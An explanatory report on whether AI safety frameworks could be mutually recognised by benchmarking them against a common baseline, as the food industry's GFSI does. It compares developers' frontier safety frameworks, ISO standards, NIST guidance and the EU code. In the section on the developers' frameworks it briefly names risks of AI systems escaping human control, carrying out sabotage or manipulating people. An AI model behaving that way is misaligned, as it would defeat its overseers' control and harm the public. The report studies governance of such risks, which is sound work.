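# Mutual recognition of AI safety frameworks through benchmarking against a common baseline

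## What does it mean to recognise a rival safety framework?

Mutual recognition of AI safety frameworks is a proposed arrangement under which a company that has shown it meets one set of safety requirements would not have to start again for everyone who prefers a different set. A safety framework here means any written set of requirements for managing safety, whether a company's own policy, a standard, or a code of practice. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a growing number of these frameworks. The food industry had the same problem earlier and dealt with it by comparing rival frameworks with one agreed set of requirements, a common baseline, and accepting those that met it.

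Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a bank. The bank wants assurance that outsiders cannot steal the model, so the developer hires auditors, who spend two months checking the company against framework A and conclude that it passes. A health ministry in another country wants the same assurance, but its purchasing rules specify framework B, which has many of the same requirements in different words. The developer can pay for a second team to examine the same server rooms and access logs, or ask the ministry to accept the first result. To accept it, the ministry must believe both that A's requirements are good enough for its purposes and that the auditors did their work properly, and it could easily believe one without the other.

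Developers already make requests of roughly this kind. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The letter concerned signatures rather than audits, which is an important difference. The following month, Newsom signed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking for a stricter version of that law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so the letter is no longer a good guide to what the company wants from California.

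*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites datasets of more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards that bear on it. According to the report, firms do not know which of these to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. This is probably hardest on small firms. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that new requirements mean staff, technology, internal policies and committees to review them, all of which slow a young company down. Doing some of this work twice can only slow it further.

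### The same aim, written two ways

Frameworks differ in what they cover, but also in the kind of requirement they contain. Take a single aim: nobody should be able to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that allow anyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it. A standards writer could put it like this:

> The organisation shall identify threats to the secrecy of its model weights, set objectives for reducing them, name a person responsible, choose suitable controls, and review every year whether the controls work.

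Or like this:

> The organisation shall encrypt all stored weights. Two authorised employees shall approve every transfer of weights out of the training cluster. Servers that hold weights shall have no direct connection to the internet. The organisation shall keep transfer logs for three years.

Both clauses are invented, but each follows a familiar pattern. The clause that begins with threats is typical of a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation must set goals, assign duties, assess risks and improve, but leaves the choice of particular controls to the organisation. ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, is an example. The clause about encryption and transfer logs is prescriptive, meaning that it names the controls, limits or tests that must be in place.

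An auditor applying the management-system clause checks for a list of threats, a responsible person, a reasoned choice of controls and a record of reviews, so two companies can pass with very different controls. Companies that pass the prescriptive clause have at least the same four controls, but the clause covers nothing else, and an attack that nobody foresaw when the clause was written may get around all four. A line-by-line comparison of the two clauses would show almost no matches, even though a careful company might satisfy both with the same precautions.

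Prescriptive requirements come in two forms, which Lisa Carnahan and Amy Phelps of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology illustrate with a water pipe in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018). A performance standard might set the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for whether it does. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, in which case a stainless steel pipe fails however much pressure it holds. They recommend performance standards where possible, because these leave room for innovation. A performance version of the weights clause might require that a team of skilled attackers, with a fixed budget and six weeks, fail to copy the weights. The result would be harder to interpret than that of a pressure test, which shows fairly directly what the pipe's buyer wants to know, because whether an attack fails depends on how good the attackers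 are.

In another household example, Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord cannot ensure that the pot is electrically safe, since the heating element can also hurt someone. Likewise, a certificate for a framework that covers only theft of model weights may be sound, but a buyer cannot learn from it whether the model will help a customer make a weapon.

### Who does the checking

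Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes testing, inspection and auditing under this term. Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. Inspection examines the thing and may rely on professional judgement. An audit gathers information about a system, process or product and evaluates how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. Any of these can supply the evidence for an attestation, a statement that the thing meets the requirements. ISO adds that an attestation is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

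ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the thing, such as an AI developer, or outside consultants acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the thing, as when the bank sends its own security staff to look around. ISO also puts regulators that protect consumers in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

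Organisations do not always fit a single label. ISO counts investors among first parties, so a cloud company that owns part of a developer and also buys its models seems to be both a first and a second party.

The resulting statement is called a declaration if a first party issues it and a certification if a third party does; ISO has no term for a statement by a second party. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration is usually enough where failure would do little harm, suitable penalties exist, or someone can take faulty products off the market. Many frontier developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on severe risks that usually ties safeguards to thresholds of model capability. A developer that reports having followed its own framework is making a declaration. The developers themselves describe the possible harms as large, and nobody can recall model weights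 once they are public, so by this reasoning the case for relying on declarations alone has to rest mostly on penalties.

### The chain behind a certificate

The bank's risk officer has never seen the developer's servers and might not be able to judge them if she had. She has a certificate backed by several organisations that she may never deal with.

The scheme owner wrote framework A and the rules for auditing against it. Those rules matter because the same requirement can be demanding or trivial depending on the evidence an auditor must see. ISO allows almost anyone to be a scheme owner, including a government authority, a trade association, or the certification body itself.

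For a management-system standard, as Carnahan and Phelps describe the process, auditors from the certification body compare the requirements with the company's written policies and procedures, then check on a continuing basis that the company follows them. The certification body decides whether to issue a certificate and publishes its scope, meaning the part of the organisation or its work that the certificate covers. The scope matters to a risk officer because a certificate for a developer's customer-support systems is no evidence about its training cluster.

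An accreditation body in turn checks the certification body. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body works impartially and is competent to do particular kinds of assessment. According to ISO, an accreditation body may draw its authority from government, contracts, scheme owners or acceptance in the market.

Somebody must also vouch for the accreditation bodies, but there is no higher tier to do it. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the international standard for their work, which makes it a first-party statement. This is supplemented by peer assessment, in which staff of one body evaluate another that does similar work. Accreditation bodies agree to accept one another on this basis. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run the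 worldwide arrangement in place of two older bodies. Global ACI (2026) explains that accreditation bodies in the arrangement recognise each other's programmes and competence as equivalent, so that certificates are accepted across borders with less repeated assessment. UKAS, the British accreditation body, states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

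That principle would help with only half of the developer's problem. If the bank's auditors are accredited, the health ministry has a reason to believe that they were competent and impartial when they checked the company against framework A, but not yet that A itself is any good. Accreditation, by definition, concerns the assessor's competence for a given task, and a competent auditor can accurately measure a company against weak requirements. Some other procedure has to assess the requirements themselves.

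### Harmonisation, equivalence and mutual recognition of results

People who want fewer duplicate audits use several words for what they want, often interchangeably. Faveri and colleagues say in a footnote that overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability all get at the same concept, which simplifies the landscape. OpenAI published its letter to Newsom under the heading "harmonized regulation", although it did not ask California to adopt Europe's text. The differences matter in practice to the bank and the ministry, because each arrangement puts the risk of a mistake in a different place.

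Under harmonisation, everyone adopts one text. The bank and the ministry agree on framework C and stop using A and B. Both must trust the process that produced C and give up the freedom to demand something else. But harmonisation does not settle who may audit, so a ministry that distrusts the bank's auditors can adopt C and still send its own team.

Equivalence leaves the texts unchanged. The ministry keeps B for its own suppliers but judges that A, though different, achieves the same purpose. To do so, the ministry has to know B's purpose, which is harder if the drafters left it vague. It must also trust its own judgement that different requirements produce a similar result. The ministry can decide unilaterally and case by case. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), an OECD working paper, describes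 equivalence as something the importing country can grant or withhold at its discretion.

Mutual recognition of results means accepting the findings of the other side's assessors. In the form that governments normally use for traded goods, the ministry keeps all its requirements. It agrees to let auditors in the bank's country check the developer against framework B and to accept their findings, and the bank's country does the same in return. Correia de Brito and colleagues stress how limited this is. The parties do not treat each other's rules as equivalent, and do not need to. Each trusts that the other side's assessors are competent and know the foreign requirements. The developer does not need a second team of auditors, but still has to satisfy both A and B.

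A more ambitious arrangement is also called mutual recognition, which probably explains some of the confusion. Two countries can recognise each other's rules in full, so that anything lawful in one may normally be sold in the other. Correia de Brito and colleagues find this rare and very demanding.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on rules for products, deals with the three arrangements in separate provisions, which bind members to different degrees. Members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. They must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's regulations as equivalent. They must accept the results of foreign assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance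 as their own. The treaty only encourages members to be willing to negotiate formal agreements on mutual recognition of results.

Under these definitions, OpenAI's proposal asked California to grant equivalence, which would have meant judging that the European code served the aims of California's own requirements. Because a signature is a promise to follow the code and not the result of an assessment, California would also have had to trust that someone in Europe was checking whether signatories kept that promise.

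### Comparison with a common baseline

Judging whether frameworks are equivalent takes more work as their number grows. Ten frameworks make 45 pairs, and each pair must be compared separately, then again whenever either text changes. The alternative is to compare each framework with one written set of requirements, which takes ten comparisons. APEDA, an Indian government export body, lists this approach among the possible bases for a mutual recognition agreement. The parties may accept each other's results because their rules are the same, because they judge the rules equivalent, or because the rules meet external criteria on which both sides agree.

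Comparing a safety framework and its rules for auditors with a common baseline is usually called benchmarking. This is unrelated to what AI researchers call benchmarking, which is scoring a model on a set of test questions. Recognition is the decision that the framework meets the baseline. The body that makes this decision need not audit any company. For example, the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) benchmarks and recognises frameworks for food safety but does no certification or accreditation itself.

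Unlike accreditation, recognition would give the health ministry a reason to think that framework A is adequate, but how good a reason depends on the baseline. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, John Howell and Stephanie Ifayemi of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, warn against letting agreement between frameworks settle at the lowest common denominator. They were writing about documentation for AI models, but the concern applies directly to safety frameworks. The quickest way to have ten frameworks recognised is to include in the baseline only what all ten already contain. The ministry would then be accepting certificates for A based on a comparison that A could not have failed.

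## How does the food industry benchmark rival safety standards?

A framework can fail GFSI's comparison, and GFSI has suspended frameworks that had passed. According to GFSI (2026), food industry leaders founded it in 2000 to reduce food safety risks, duplicate audits and costs. It is part of the Consumer Goods Forum, a global industry network, and a Steering Committee drawn from food companies makes its main decisions. In May 2023 the committee's new members came from the snack maker Mondelez, the supermarket chain Pick n Pay and Yum, which owns KFC, according to the Consumer Goods Forum's *GFSI Welcomes New Steering Committee Members* (2023). The companies judging the frameworks therefore include buyers of food and manufacturers whose own plants may be certified under them.

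GFSI uses the term certification programme for a food safety framework together with its rules for auditors. Four of the best known are FSSC 22000, BRCGS, SQF and IFS. A cheese factory that wants a certificate picks one of these and hires a certification body to audit the factory. GFSI compares the programme with its Benchmarking Requirements. Its slogan is "once certified, recognised everywhere", and the hope is that a buyer who asked for one recognised programme will accept a certificate from another. The current version of the requirements is v2024, with handbooks dated 13 November 2024.

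### From application to decision

An applicant must first show that there is demand for its programme. In the v2024 handbook, GFSI (2024) asks for signed letters of support from at least three organisations, such as retailers, caterers or manufacturers. The applicant also needs contracts with certification bodies, preferably two, and at least one accreditation body from the worldwide arrangement whose members accept one another's work. According to its summary of changes, GFSI (2024) no longer requires a programme to have operated for 12 months or to have ten valid certificates for each category of food business in the application. This makes it easier to launch a new programme, but it may leave a reviewer with few audits to examine.

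If GFSI accepts the application, the two sides sign a contract and have 12 months to finish, although the Steering Committee can allow longer. GFSI appoints an expert, the Benchmark Leader, to carry out the review.

The scheme owner makes the first comparison itself. It explains on GFSI's forms whether and how its programme covers each requirement, and cites the exact page and clause. This typically takes three months. The Benchmark Leader then spends about four weeks checking the answers and marks each one as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned. A programme has to meet every requirement, so strict rules on hygiene cannot make up for lax rules on auditors. The scheme owner can explain its answers on a conference call and submit better evidence. If the programme would need a substantial rewrite, the Benchmark Leader can recommend going straight to a decision.

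Up to this point the review covers documents that the applicant chose to send. The Benchmark Leader next spends between one and a half and three days at the scheme owner's office, looking for signs that people follow the rules. They examine records of past audits, check how long audits lasted, and ask why certification bodies considered particular auditors qualified for particular foods. A programme with excellent rules can do badly at this stage if its certification bodies have been ignoring them. The scheme owner then has 15 working days to send a plan for correcting each problem, with an analysis of the cause and evidence of what the owner has done so far.

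GFSI publishes the self-assessment and the Benchmark Leader's report on its website for four weeks of public comment, so anyone can check the clause-by-clause reasoning. This seems to be one of the better features of the process. However, the scheme owner must approve both documents before GFSI publishes them, and it also agrees to the final report and the summary that goes to the Steering Committee. These approvals probably catch factual mistakes, but they also give the scheme owner several chances to argue for gentler wording, and outsiders don't see the earlier drafts.

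Once the scheme owner has fixed every problem and answered the public comments, the Steering Committee decides by consensus whether to recognise the programme. The handbook is inconsistent about what happens if consensus fails, as one passage refers to a majority vote and another to 75% of a quorum. After a refusal, GFSI must give written reasons, and the scheme owner has 30 working days to appeal.

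### After recognition

Every year the scheme owner reports changes to its organisation and rules, and the Benchmark Leader carries out two desk reviews and another office visit. For each desk review, the Benchmark Leader selects at least five audits by various certification bodies and asks for the reports, contracts and auditors' qualifications. It selects more if five would not be representative or if complaints have raised doubts. In a programme with thousands of certificates, a sample of this size could reveal that certification bodies were routinely sending unqualified auditors, but it would be much less likely to include a single factory where an auditor had missed something serious.

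GFSI can suspend a programme that no longer meets its requirements. In December 2022, it suspended IFS (International Featured Standards) for three months, saying that it wanted to maintain trust in recognised programmes. It reinstated IFS on 8 March 2023 after deciding that the scheme owner had fixed the problems. According to *IFS suspension lifted by GFSI*, a notice from the certification body DNV, GFSI would not recognise audits from the suspension period even after reinstatement. A factory audited in January therefore had a certificate that GFSI did not recognise, regardless of the factory's own hygiene. The Equitable Food Initiative's programme was also suspended, and its board withdrew from recognition in May 2025 while the suspension was still in place, according to GFSI's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

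When GFSI publishes a new version of the Benchmarking Requirements, every recognised programme must repeat the whole process. Scheme owners normally have nine months to apply. For v2024, GFSI originally planned to take applications from 6 January 2025, with a September deadline for programmes it already recognised. The timetable evidently slipped, because GFSI did not announce until 26 November 2025 that it had opened benchmarking against v2024 under a new governance framework. At least one programme, CanadaGAP for fresh fruit and vegetables, has since gained recognition against the new version.

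A new version affects factories later still. The owner of the FSSC 22000 scheme, for example, published version 7 in May 2026, partly to align it with v2024, according to UKAS. DNV's *FSSC 22000 Version 7 for food safety released with limited changes* reports a 12-month transition for certified companies, beginning in 2027. A requirement that GFSI settled in late 2024 may therefore take more than three years to reach some factories.

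Benchmarking can also delay improvements that a scheme owner initiates. GLOBALG.A.P., a programme for farms, released a new version of its standard, but farms whose customers wanted recognised certificates had to keep using the old one until GFSI had examined the replacement. DNV's *The updated GLOBALG.A.P. IFA Version 6* gives 6 August 2024 as the date from which audits under the new version counted. GFSI acknowledges that gaps can arise while a programme is waiting, and now lets certified sites ask to extend their previous recognition to cover them.

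### Governance of the programme

The comparison under the Benchmarking Requirements covers how the scheme owner runs the programme (Part II) and what the standard requires of a food business (Part III).

ISO allows a certification body to own a scheme, but GFSI's *Benchmark Requirements Implementation Handbook* (2024) bars any certification body, or group of them, from developing, managing or owning a recognised programme. It also bars the scheme owner from selling consultancy on its programme. Without these rules, a company could write the requirements, charge a factory for help in meeting them, and charge it again for certifying that it meets them.

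Part II gives the most detail on auditors. They need at least two years of full-time work in food safety, and time spent auditing does not count, because auditors do not manage food safety at a site. They also need a relevant degree or equivalent course, plus separate training in hazard analysis. New auditors must complete at least three audits under assessment, and an assessor must watch at least one of them in full. After qualifying, they normally have to carry out five on-site audits a year to stay in practice. GFSI makes no exception for auditors who were already working when a requirement came in.

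The certification body must be accredited, as for any ordinary certificate. GFSI also requires the scheme owner to monitor its certification bodies by reviewing their audit files and visiting their offices, and to discuss the results with each at least once a year. GFSI samples the records of this monitoring and asks how certification bodies calculate the length of an audit. Audit length matters because certification bodies compete for customers, and a short visit is cheaper but can miss more.

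A certified business must have one full audit every 12 months on average. For most factories, at least one audit every three years must be unannounced. The certified company owns the audit report and decides who can read it. A buyer who has only the certificate knows that the factory passed, but may not know by what margin.

### Content of the standard

Part III has separate sets of requirements for 20 categories of business, from fish farming to food packaging. Most food businesses must use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method of finding where food could become dangerous and setting controls at those points. They must also have a wider food safety management system and follow good practice for their trade. GFSI bases these requirements on the Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards.

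Most of the clauses that GFSI added or changed in v2024 name an activity or a result and leave the method open. For example, a programme must require food businesses to establish cleaning and disinfection routines and verify that they work, but GFSI does not specify a detergent or a temperature. The scheme owner decides how a site should meet the requirements. GFSI considers dictating this beyond its own remit, so it gives detailed guidance on Part II but none on Part III.

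GFSI says experts build the requirements by consensus, which keeps some proposals out. During consultation on the v2024 draft, an accreditation body suggested a reference to one more international accreditation document. GFSI (2024) replied that it could not reach consensus. This shows how a requirement that many participants would accept could still be left out, which is a mild version of the lowest-common-denominator problem that Howell and Ifayemi worry about. However, one rejected comment on a technical point does not show that the baseline is weak.

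### One requirement in two different standards

Because Part III leaves methods open, very different standards can satisfy it. DNV's *GFSI recognised food safety certification* describes some recognised standards as more prescriptive and others as more systems-based. FSSC 22000, which belongs to a non-profit foundation, is more systems-based. Its core is ISO 22000, a management-system standard for food safety. The foundation adds prerequisite programmes, which are more concrete rules on basics such as cleaning and pest control, and some requirements of its own. SQF is more prescriptive, at least on some subjects.

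One of these subjects is who has to understand the hazard analysis. A clause that GFSI introduced in v2024 requires a food business to use "appropriate knowledge and expertise" when developing its HACCP system. ISO 22000 leaves the company to decide what competence its people need and to make sure they have it. SQF is much more specific. According to a SafetyCulture checklist for SQF audits, each site must have a practitioner and a substitute, both of them employees who are responsible for managing the site's SQF system and have completed a HACCP course.

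Suppose a small bakery relies on a freelance microbiologist with twenty years of experience to develop its hazard analysis, and nobody on the staff has taken a HACCP course. The bakery might well satisfy ISO 22000 on this point if it can show what the microbiologist knows and how she works with the staff. It would fail SQF until it had trained two of its own employees. Yet a reviewer could reasonably mark both standards as aligned with GFSI's clause, since each requires somebody with suitable knowledge and the clause leaves open who that should be. (This is an illustration of the method. GFSI recognised earlier versions of both programmes before it introduced the clause.)

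GFSI checks only whether a programme meets the baseline's requirements and gives no credit for anything extra. A retailer that wants trained employees on site would have good reason to prefer SQF, but it couldn't learn this from GFSI's recognition of both programmes.

Programmes can also differ in the evidence auditors must collect. Under GFSI's v2024 requirements, a food business needs a plan for assessing its food safety culture that covers at least communication, training, employee feedback and performance measurement. BRCGS, another recognised programme, has its own rules on the plan, and a SafetyCulture checklist for BRCGS includes a requirement that a senior manager be available during the audit to discuss whether the plan is working. GFSI's clause has no such requirement. A BRCGS auditor may therefore learn something about a factory's management that an auditor who only read the plan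 would miss.

### Standards that belong to governments

Until v2024, a government-owned programme could not apply for recognition. GFSI did compare some government standards, but only with Part III, under a category called Technical Equivalence that it set up in 2014. If a government standard's content matched the baseline, GFSI "acknowledged" it. GFSI kept the word "recognised" for private programmes that had passed on both content and governance.

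Food Quality & Safety explains that government programmes have a "differing structure". Part II assumes that a scheme owner takes no part in certification and controls certification bodies through contracts. A ministry may have legal powers instead of contracts and may employ its own inspectors, so it could fail several clauses even if its programme is sound. According to the Consumer Goods Forum, the first scheme that GFSI acknowledged was China's HACCP scheme, which came from the Certification and Accreditation Administration of China. As its name suggests, this agency oversees much of what Part II expects a scheme owner to arrange with others. GFSI later acknowledged a standard for produce growers from the US Department of Agriculture.

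Acknowledgement gives a buyer less assurance than recognition. It means that the government's standard contains the right elements, but GFSI has not examined how the government chooses auditors or whether anyone reviews their work, so a factory could be certified to a sound standard after a poor audit.

According to Food Safety Magazine, GFSI decided in 2020 to review the Technical Equivalence category after stakeholders raised concerns about what it meant for GFSI's aim of safe food. GFSI (2022) reported that the 40 stakeholders surveyed for the review in December 2021 broadly agreed that Technical Equivalence improved food safety. This is weak evidence, because the survey collected opinions rather than data on contamination or illness, and the respondents included owners of acknowledged standards, who said that acknowledgement had improved their status.

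The Steering Committee was apparently not persuaded, and in April 2023 it voted unanimously to phase the category out. GFSI no longer takes new applications for it, but standards that already have the status keep it until the end of their current cycle. In v2024, GFSI also removed the rule against public ownership, so a government can now apply for full recognition if it is willing to have its governance examined. GFSI is exploring with several public standard owners whether this is feasible.

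### What recognition leaves to buyers

GFSI's recognition of a certification programme does not oblige buyers to accept its certificates. GFSI points out that many buying companies require suppliers to hold a certificate from some recognised programme, so recognition can determine whether a supplier is considered. But a supermarket can still insist on BRCGS and reject FSSC 22000. In 2012, Food Engineering's *GFSI Update* reported that certain customers might prefer a particular scheme. One processor, Cuisine Solutions, had chosen BRC, as BRCGS was then known, because it exported a lot to the United Kingdom. In the same article, a programme manager at the certification body TÜV SÜD America said that GFSI had never intended to create a single global standard and wanted scheme owners to keep competing above a shared minimum.

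GFSI would find it hard to compel acceptance even if it wanted to. Its members include competing companies, and a collective promise about which certificates to accept could raise questions under competition law. GFSI requires everyone who deals with it to follow the Consumer Goods Forum's antitrust rules.

A buyer can also accept a recognized certificate and still add its own requirements. Checking an extra requirement may take an auditor only a few more hours if it is done during the same visit. But if several buyers each add different requirements, some of the duplication that recognition was supposed to remove comes back.

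How many audits a supplier avoids therefore depends mostly on its customers. Suppose a cheese factory has three customers, each asking for a different recognised programme. The factory needs only one audit if all three agree to accept any of these programmes, but it still needs three if each customer insists on its own choice. GFSI presents mutual acceptance as a way to reduce duplicate audits. This is plausible for suppliers whose customers accept any recognised programme, but it describes how the arrangement should work, not how many audits suppliers have actually avoided.

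The number of certificates in circulation is a poor measure of how many audits suppliers undergo. A factory certified under two recognised programmes adds two to the total, even though this duplication is the problem GFSI was founded to solve. Researchers could get better evidence by following suppliers over several years and counting all their food safety audits, including those by customers' own staff. They could then compare suppliers whose customers began to accept any recognised certificate with similar suppliers whose customers did not. They would have to leave out audits of working conditions or environmental damage, because GFSI's baseline covers neither and these audits could increase even as food safety audits fell.

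## Which AI safety frameworks compete, and how far do they agree?

GFSI's applicants are similar, since each has a standard for food businesses and rules for auditing against it. Competing AI safety frameworks differ much more. They include company policies, general guidance on risk and a code that supports a European law, and only one of the main frameworks leads to a certificate.

| Framework | Author | Content | Certificate |
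|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | The developers themselves | Thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards that go with them | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation | Yes |
| ISO 31000 | ISO | Guidelines on managing any kind of risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The same joint committee | Guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI | No |
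| AI Risk Management Framework | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary guidance on AI risks | No |
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Commitments on severe risks from the most capable models | No, but developers can sign it |

### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May a larger group of developers promised to write their own. Twelve had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them, and another six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Some developers must now publish a framework by law.

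The frameworks share an outline. Each names a few severe risks, most often chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. It then describes what level of capability would be dangerous, how the company will test for it, and what safeguards should follow. Companies have made quite different choices within this outline. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta texts described here are the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues examined.

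OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and a board committee can reverse their decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly uses a single threshold for each risk. It covers more kinds of risk than most, including AI that manipulates people, and ties its thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. For example, it describes how an attacker might automate the takeover of a large, well-protected corporate network and which abilities a model would need to help.

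The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research.

Nobody certifies companies against these policies. The nearest equivalent is an outside review of whether a company followed its own rules. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, promises such an audit every year. Anthropic commissions a similar review about once a year, covering only whether it followed its main procedures.

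### Standards and official guidance

ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any risk. It describes a cycle in which an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares them with its own criteria, and treats those it finds unacceptable. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this cycle to AI. Neither text lists the risks that an AI developer should worry about, and both are advisory, so an auditor has no firm requirements to certify against.

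ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI published in December 2023, sets firm requirements, including an AI policy, an assessment of effects on people and internal audits. It covers any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a frontier developer and a company with a customer-service chatbot can both be certified to it.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework groups recommended activities under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and organisations can adopt as many as they like.

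The EU's code, published in July 2025, is harder to classify. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter promises to assess severe risks from its models, reduce them, and report serious incidents. It must also write its own safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. A frontier safety framework can therefore be both a rival to the code and part of complying with it. One company may also have several frameworks. Anthropic keeps its responses to legal requirements in separate documents, so Stelling and colleagues had to choose between its main policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. They chose the main policy because it was more comprehensive. Anyone benchmarking developers' frameworks would have to make the same choice.

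### When a model crosses a threshold

The frameworks differ on whether a model crosses a threshold when it speeds up its developer's research.

Anthropic treats its threshold as met if models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In its example, if growth in computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth in one. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's self-improvement threshold requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Starting from Anthropic's example, that rate would multiply effective scale by about 59,000 in a year. The companies measure normal progress differently,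 so the comparison is rough, but a threefold acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold while falling well short of OpenAI's.

Under the 2025 frameworks, developers commit to different responses when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level, but does not address withdrawing models that customers already use. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only where the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment might not apply if a competitor's model could already give an attacker the same help. Google DeepMind lists measures that its response "may include", and xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are serious enough. Stelling and colleagues gave no developer more than 50% for its commitment to stop when safeguards are inadequate.

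ISO 31000 leaves it to the organisation to set any risk threshold. After comparing a risk with its own criteria, an organisation may add controls, investigate further, keep its existing controls, or do nothing more. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that a company had assessed the risk and responded according to its own process. A company with lenient criteria could pass this audit and continue training its model.

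NIST's framework advises that where a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. This advice is not binding, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The EU code is stricter in form. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it wrote down beforehand. Otherwise it must act, which can include withdrawing the model. The signatory still writes the criteria, although the AI Office can question them.

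The frameworks broadly agree that dangerous capabilities call for some response, but they disagree about where the danger begins and whether a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. These disagreements matter to a health ministry that relies on one framework and receives an audit against another, because one company could stop where another continues, even if both followed their frameworks perfectly.

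### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model that needed the next set of safeguards could not go into use until they were in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

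The industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's plan for itself differ greatly at the threshold for automated research. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The same should be true of a malicious employee, and the controls should bind the chief executive. Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish the results. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

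Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development where it has a clear lead, and it aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

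Anthropic slightly overstates how strict its previous policy was when it says the policy required it to reduce risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. Stelling and colleagues found a clause in version 2.2 under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached similar capabilities without them. The rewritten policy made this exception a central principle.

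It also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. None of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 assessment contained a commitment not to interfere with outside findings, so an assessor using the same criteria would presumably give the new policy more credit on this point and less for its promise to stop.

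Anthropic now sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. One goal was to build a method for breaking its own safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap two weeks later. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but points out that it still depends largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

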